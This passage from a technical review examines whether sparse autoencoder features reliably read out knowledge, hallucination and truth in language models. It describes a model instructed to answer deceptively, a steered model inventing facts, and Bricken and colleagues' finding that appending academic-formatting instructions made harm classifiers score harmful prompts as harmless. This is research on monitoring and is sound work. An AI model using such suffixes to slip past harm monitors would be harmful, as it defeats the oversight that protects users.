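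The same test on the ambiguity label would help separate the two explanations. The features could be missing information there, because the autoencoder came from the base model and seemed to reconstruct the final formatting token poorly. The result also comes from one model and one layer, and Zavattari and colleagues report it as a secondary observation. Still, it is a reason to interpret a low score from a small readout carefully. If a knowledge readout with ten features has an AUROC of 0.6, the model might not represent the property, or ten features might just be too few to capture it.

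In real models, nobody knows which concepts the autoencoder should have found. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others are special cases of a broader one, as "golden retriever" is of "dog". Every feature is a linear direction, the structure that autoencoders are designed to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs on this data, each with 4,096 features, and none recovered the true features perfectly.

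The autoencoders were again poor at detecting when a concept was present, even though every concept here was well defined. This makes it less likely that vague concepts, such as harmful intent, fully explain the earlier negative results.

In the same benchmark, Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Since Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, a readout on Gemma 3 might do better than the Gemma 2 readouts described above. But Kantamneni and colleagues included a Matryoshka autoencoder among their eight designs and found no significant gain from the newer designs on real text.

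### Studies that favour features

The strongest result for features under shift comes from Bricken and colleagues. They translated one of their synthetic datasets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, and the one on raw activations had 0.90.

This is consistent with the "living room" result, because a classifier with many features can still work when some of them don't activate on Korean text, which isn't possible with a single feature. The setting was also favourable, because Bricken and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on data that was 90% biology. Raw activations did slightly better on their one non-synthetic dataset. They asked readers to treat all of these results as preliminary, like those shared at a lab meeting.

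The main published counterexample comes from Gallifant and colleagues, whose on/off features beat a probe on the model's activations. Their features came from every token of the text, but their probe used only the last token, so the objection about pooling applies. Kantamneni and colleagues raised this objection and reported that switching to on/off features did not help significantly in their own tests.

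Gallifant and colleagues respond that the answer may depend on the task. When detecting toxic text in several languages, they found that using all the features preserved more information than keeping a few chosen by mean difference. With training and test data in the same language, F1 was 0.85 to 0.90 for all the features, 0.80 to 0.85 for the probe and 0.75 to 0.80 for small selections. Classifiers trained on English lost 15% to 20% of their F1 on other languages. Averaged over transfers between languages, though, the small selections had a higher mean F1 and varied less than the full set. A top-k readout may therefore be somewhat more stable, but with lower peak accuracy.

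Sparse autoencoder features also predicted whether the 9B chat model would answer factual questions correctly, a task close to the purpose of a knowledge readout. With the right passage in the prompt, the features reached an F1 above 0.8 and generally beat the last-token probe. Removing or swapping the passage lowered the score by about 20%. Features from the 2B model predicted the 9B model's answers nearly as well as the 9B model's own features. This transfer is useful for monitoring, but it suggests that part of the score reflects how hard a question is for any model.

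### Finding mistakes in the data

Inspecting features has been more useful for checking datasets than for making predictions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical text and has an AUROC of 0.76 on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. When they read the sentences where the feature and the label differed, the label often seemed wrong. They had three language models vote on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels.

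They then used the original labels to train a linear probe, a 128-feature probe and a classifier based on that one feature. All three had about the same accuracy against the majority vote. The single-feature classifier did best on the mislabelled sentences alone, and the linear probe did worst.

This is weaker evidence for the feature than it seems, because a classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would get every mislabelled sentence wrong, while a coin flip would get half of them right. A classifier can therefore do better on these sentences by fitting the labels poorly. Since the overall accuracies were similar, the single feature must have done worse than the linear probe on the correctly labelled sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that the linear probe's disagreements with the labels revealed the same kinds of labelling error.

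Bricken and colleagues found that one feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words with research quotes. They wrote three such instructions and added each to the end of 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature-based classifier and the one that used raw activations then scored almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Endings suggested by the raw activations with the largest weights, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", had little effect.

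A linear probe can also reveal such problems. Kantamneni and colleagues ran one over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, looked at where it scored highest, and found a flaw they had first noticed through a feature. But looking up a feature's description takes much less work. Smith and colleagues point out that the autoencoder can come from a model other than the one under study, because the flaws are in the data. For example, a researcher can use Gemma Scope to clean a dataset and then train a linear probe on a different model.

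## Whether the score tracks knowledge or something that goes with it

A feature can do well on held-out data and still track something other than the labeled property. In one dataset of human-written and AI-written texts that Kantamneni and colleagues inspected, a single feature that fired on punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. They read only the last token of each text, so one kind of text must have ended in punctuation more often than the other. If a feature is simply on or off, an AUROC of 0.82 requires its firing rates on the two classes to differ by 64 percentage points, such as 80% and 16%.

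In a knowledge readout, the accidental cue might be the length or spelling of a name. To detect such an artifact feature, a researcher has to change the suspected cue while keeping the property the same.

### Inserting tokens

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this with features that seem to detect reasoning. They compared step-by-step solutions with ordinary web text and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. Solutions contain words such as "wait" and "therefore" much more often than web text does, so a feature that only detects "wait" could rank highly. The test for each feature has three steps:

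1. Find the tokens on which the feature is most active in the reasoning text.
2. Insert a few of them into ordinary text, for example three single tokens at the start or spread throughout, or one three-token phrase.
3. Measure how much the feature's activation rises, again as a Cohen's d, and keep the largest rise across the different ways of inserting.

If a few stray words activate the feature in text that contains no reasoning, those words are enough to explain the activation. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, with a 16K Gemma Scope autoencoder at layer 21 and two sources of reasoning text.

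| Effect of inserting tokens | Features from maths solutions | Features from general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 6 | 6 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 7 | 4 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 23 | 33 |
| Negligible | 42 | 57 |

In Gemma 2 9B, 36 of 78 features and 43 of 100 responded to the inserted tokens, most of them weakly. In the paper's main experiments, on two Gemma 3 models and a reasoning model based on Llama, 45% to 90% of features responded, many of them strongly. Stray words therefore explain much less of the selection in Gemma 2 9B than those figures suggest.

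Ma and colleagues then took 40 of the Gemma 2 9B features that had not responded and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. It wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature strongly, and paraphrased real reasoning until the feature stopped activating. It judged that none of the 40 was a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is strict, because the search could run for ten rounds and needed only three counterexamples of each kind, and a feature with an AUROC of 0.9 has plenty of exceptions to find. No feature passed in any of the models, so we don't know whether a genuine one would pass.

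The paper also gives a reason to expect artifact features from a sparse autoencoder. Suppose that reasoning adds a vector h to the residual stream:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread randomly over many other directions. If the autoencoder penalises the sum of its activations with strength λ, it does best by shrinking each component by λ/2 and dropping any component smaller than that. Take a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and 100 other directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The other components are typically around 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so nearly all are dropped and only 1.2% of their combined squared length remains.

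This calculation assumes a perfect decoder and a different penalty from Gemma Scope's, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation. But it suggests why a punctuation mark gets its own feature, while a property such as "this request is ambiguous" may be spread across too many features for ten to capture.

A researcher can adapt the token test to entity recognition. To check whether the selected features respond to the surname "James", she can give it to an invented player, such as Wilson James, and see whether the support score rises. Misspelling a famous name is less informative, because a feature for unknown entities and a feature for odd spellings would both fire on a name like "Michael Joordan".

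### An audit of multiple-choice answering

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, checked for artifacts in features that predict wrong answers. They gave the chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B over 22,000 multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, on subjects including science, medicine and common misconceptions. Each question appeared in three prompt templates and four answer orders, and the model gave either a letter alone or a letter with an explanation before or after it. They read the residual stream at two layers per model, using Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders with 16K and 65K features.

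They split the questions before creating these versions, so every version of a question stayed in the same part:

- **Discovery (60%).** They trained regressions on feature activations to predict errors and related quantities, such as the margin. The margin is the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its score for the strongest wrong letter, so it is negative when the model is wrong. They kept up to 100 features from each regression.
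- **Validation (20%).** They gave more credit to features from regressions that worked well on these questions, combined the evidence across datasets and removed likely artifacts.
- **Test (20%).** They measured the final predictions and changed the activations of the surviving features to see whether the answers changed.

To find artifacts, they computed four numbers for each feature. The first measures how much the feature's activation depends on which letter is correct, across versions of the same question. The second measures how much the activation depends on the template, and the third measures how much it varies when only the order of the answers changes. The fourth is the feature's strongest association with a property of the text, such as length or topic. They converted each number to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting. A feature's artifact risk is the highest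 of its four percentiles, and they rejected any feature with a risk above 0.80.

This criterion is stricter than it sounds because it uses the highest of four percentiles. If the four were independent, a feature would stay at or below 0.80 on all of them with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. About 59% of features would then count as artifacts even if none depended much on format, because percentiles only rank features against each other. Nourbakhsh and colleagues warn against reading the risk as a probability of contamination.

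The third number is also a fairer test of knowledge features than of error features. What a model knows about chemistry should not depend on whether the right answer is listed first or last, so a knowledge feature should pass. But a model may answer correctly in one order and wrongly in another, so a feature that accurately tracked those errors would vary with the order and be penalised for it.

Regressions on up to 1,000 features at the last prompt token separated wrong from correct answers with an average test AUROC of 0.715. The average was 0.569 when they used only the tokens of the question. Those tokens come before the answer options, so their activations are the same for every order of the options and can't predict errors that depend on the order. Even so, the low AUROC suggests that most of the signal comes from how the model handles the options, not from whether it recognises the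 subject.

### HalluSAE under the same criterion

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested an adapted version of *HalluSAE*, the hallucination detector mentioned earlier. Its ranking rule estimates how far each feature pushes the model towards the wrong answer:

$$C_i = f_i\; d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

Here fᵢ is the activation, dᵢ is the feature's decoder column, and the two u's are the directions that the model's output layer uses to score the wrong and correct tokens. The detector is a logistic regression on the 100 features with the largest values. The original paper calls these features causal, but C estimates only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

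The two papers give very different pictures of what this selection adds. The original used Gemma 2 9B and layers 23 to 35.

| | Selected features (AUROC) | Random features (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE's own test, HaluEval (360 test items) | 0.929 | 0.76 |
| HalluSAE's own test, TriviaQA (4,000 items, no retraining) | 0.804 | 0.68 |
| Adapted version, eight multiple-choice datasets | 0.775 | 0.761 |

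In the adapted version, features chosen with the rule scored 0.014 higher than 100 random active features. This does not refute the original result, because the adaptation used different models, two layers instead of thirteen and a different kind of question. But the original comparison is also uncertain, because the paper reports an AUROC of 0.76 on HaluEval for 100 random features from layers 23 to 35, but 0.71 in another experiment with 130 random features from the same layers.

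Two of the features that the original paper highlights look like artifacts of the dataset. One fires on false answers that replace the correct year with 1993. The other fires when a number is off by a fixed amount, such as four years. A model's natural mistakes are unlikely to follow such regular patterns. The patterns may come from how somebody wrote the false answers. If so, spotting them would raise the detector's score on a test of 360 items from the same collection.

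Of the 711 features that the adapted detectors used, 95.5% exceeded the artifact threshold in every setting where a detector used them. When each setting is counted separately, 98.9% exceeded it, well above the 59% expected from four independent percentiles. The detectors therefore seem to use features tied to format disproportionately often. Part of the difference may come from how often the features fire. In a closely related comparison, the median feature was active on 58% of prompts, against about 0.13% for the random features. A feature that is active on most prompts has more chances to vary with the template or the order of the answers.

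Features that passed the criterion weren't always clean either. After filtering, Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept 55 features for the interventions that didn't require knowing the correct answer, and 26 of these were still labeled as format or topic patterns.

### Changing the features to see whether the answer changes

The model could still never use a feature that is free of artifacts. To test this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed one feature at a time and ran the rest of the model. They tried five edits for each feature and prompt: setting the activation to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations.

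| Features edited | Tokens edited | Edits | Average size of the change in margin | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Random | Question | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Selected | Options | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
| Random | Options | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |
| Selected | Last prompt token | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
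| Random | Last prompt token | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
| HalluSAE | Last prompt token | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

On the question and options, the selected features corrected wrong answers at about three times the rate of random ones, but they also made as many right answers wrong. The threefold advantage comes mostly from counting the same prompts several times, since the 35 corrections involved only 14 combinations of feature and prompt. If each combination is counted once, the selected features corrected 14 of 8,256 (0.17%) and the random features corrected 8 of 5,709 (0.14%).

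The HalluSAE features moved the margin much more than any other features did, but they were no better than random features at correcting answers. So a feature can predict errors and even change the model's preferences without giving researchers a way to fix the errors.

Entity-recognition features had a much stronger effect. Ferrando and colleagues took the features they had found with the base model and tested them on the chat model, using 100 questions about entities it did not know. They added a multiple of the feature's decoder column to the residual stream, at the last token of the name and the formatting tokens after the question:

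$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d$$

Adding the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about players, movies, cities and songs. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown instead of declining to answer. Ten random features, added at the same layer and strength, served as a comparison. The effects of the entity features were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

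The added vector was about twice as long as the residual-stream vector, a much bigger disturbance than would normally occur in the model. Ferrando and colleagues also altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. That result is more convincing because it shows that the model was already using the direction without the added vector.

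They also found a possible mechanism. Some attention heads copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Adding the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous.

### A replication on a larger model

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898), and a linear probe reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941). Vicentino calls the two statistically indistinguishable and concludes that the feature's contribution is interpretability. But the intervals are wide enough that the probe could be considerably better.

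Steering with the single feature did not make the model better at choosing when to refuse. Removing 200 selected features at once had a clear effect on refusals, 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than the effect of removing 200 random ones. But it also made the model invent more answers, so it was not successful control over refusals. When another language model, Claude, marked the answers, the share of wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

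Before any intervention, only 8% of answers about "known" entities were correct, so "known" in this study can't have meant that the model could answer those questions. An AUROC of 0.814 for that label is evidence that the model recognizes these entities, though it may have few usable facts about them.

### Why a feature can predict without causing

Suppose that early layers compute how familiar a name is and write the result along two separate directions in the residual stream, but later layers use only the first. A feature that reads the second direction would indicate familiarity perfectly, but deleting it wouldn't change the model's output. Selecting features by label wouldn't favor a feature that reads the first direction over this one, because both track the label equally well.

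Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this kind of difference in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively and used a linear probe for truth at layer 20. They ranked the features of a 16K Gemma Scope autoencoder by how closely each decoder column aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is still far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

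They then found that deleting features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, while deleting those only on the probe's list changed 6% and deleting random ones changed 1%. The 27% came from deleting 54 shared features, and deleting 16 changed 13%. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, deleting shared features changed 12.2% of answers and deleting probe-only features changed 8.5%. The shared features still had a larger effect, but the gap was smaller than the one between 27% and 6%. Part of the gap also comes from the selection method, because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the same choice that they then measured.

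The changed answers were not more truthful. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way. Deleting the features mainly removed what had led the model to answer "True".

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone and colleagues' study of real and invented entities, found good detection but weak control for entity recognition, the same pattern seen for truth.

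A failed intervention is just as easy to overinterpret. Suppose later layers add up ten copies of the familiarity signal and treat the name as known if the total is more than half its usual value. Deleting any four copies doesn't change the outcome, even though each is a good indicator and the model uses all of them. An intervention can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong token, too late a layer or too small a change. Vicentino's result with one feature therefore doesn't show that Qwen lacks information about which entities it knows, and the AUROC of 0.814 is direct evidence that it has some.

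Successful steering is ambiguous too. Adding a direction that made the word "Unfortunately" more likely might produce refusals even if the direction had nothing to do with recognising names. Also, a readout measures activations with the encoder row, while steering adds the decoder column. The two can point in different directions, so an experiment on one is only indirect evidence about the other.

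### Knowing and saying

A readout can also differ from the model's answers. In Villuri and colleagues' study of logical arguments, the model answered "yes" on all 1,703 trials when asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Its answers therefore did not distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.964.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish two possibilities when a model seems to know an answer but fails to express it: a miscalibrated answer and concealed knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's raw score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is 6, 5 and 4 for three valid arguments and 3, 2 and 1 for three invalid ones. The model answers "yes" every time because every margin is above zero, but every valid argument has a higher margin than every invalid one. The answers are miscalibrated, and moving the cutoff from zero to 3.5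 would correct them without any access to the model's activations.

Suppose the margin is about 4 for every argument, valid or not, but a probe still separates the valid arguments from the invalid ones. The information is then present inside the model but missing from its answer scores. This is what "concealed knowledge" means here. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to hide anything, since later layers may not use what earlier layers computed.

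A model that answers "yes" to every question may or may not favor "yes" over "no" by a larger margin when "yes" is correct. The fair comparison for a readout is therefore the AUROC of that margin, not the accuracy of the model's answers. If the margin does as well as the readout, the readout adds no information beyond what is in the output.

A readout that beats the margin may still not have detected a conclusion that the model computed. A probe with thousands of fitted weights could combine details of an argument's form into a judgement of validity that the model never computed. A readout with ten equally weighted features has less freedom to do this.

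The same problem arises with questions about entities. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown ones. In the multiple-choice study, Gemma 3 1B was wrong on 56% of test prompts, averaged over the datasets, and on 52% of all test prompts it gave a wrong letter a probability of at least 70%. A confident answer from these models is poor evidence of knowledge. A support score could therefore add useful information, but it would have to outperform the margin to show this.

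Suppose LeBron James gets a high support score from a readout that has passed a clean test. A researcher can then say that the model's activations on his name resemble those on names labelled as known, and that most new names of the same kind with scores this high would also be labelled known. If the label required two correct attributes, the model will probably get at least two right. The score doesn't show which two, so it can't support the claim that the model knows his birth date. It also doesn't show that the model uses the selected features when it answers. If the model gets his birth date wrong, the high score isn't evidence that it knew the right one.
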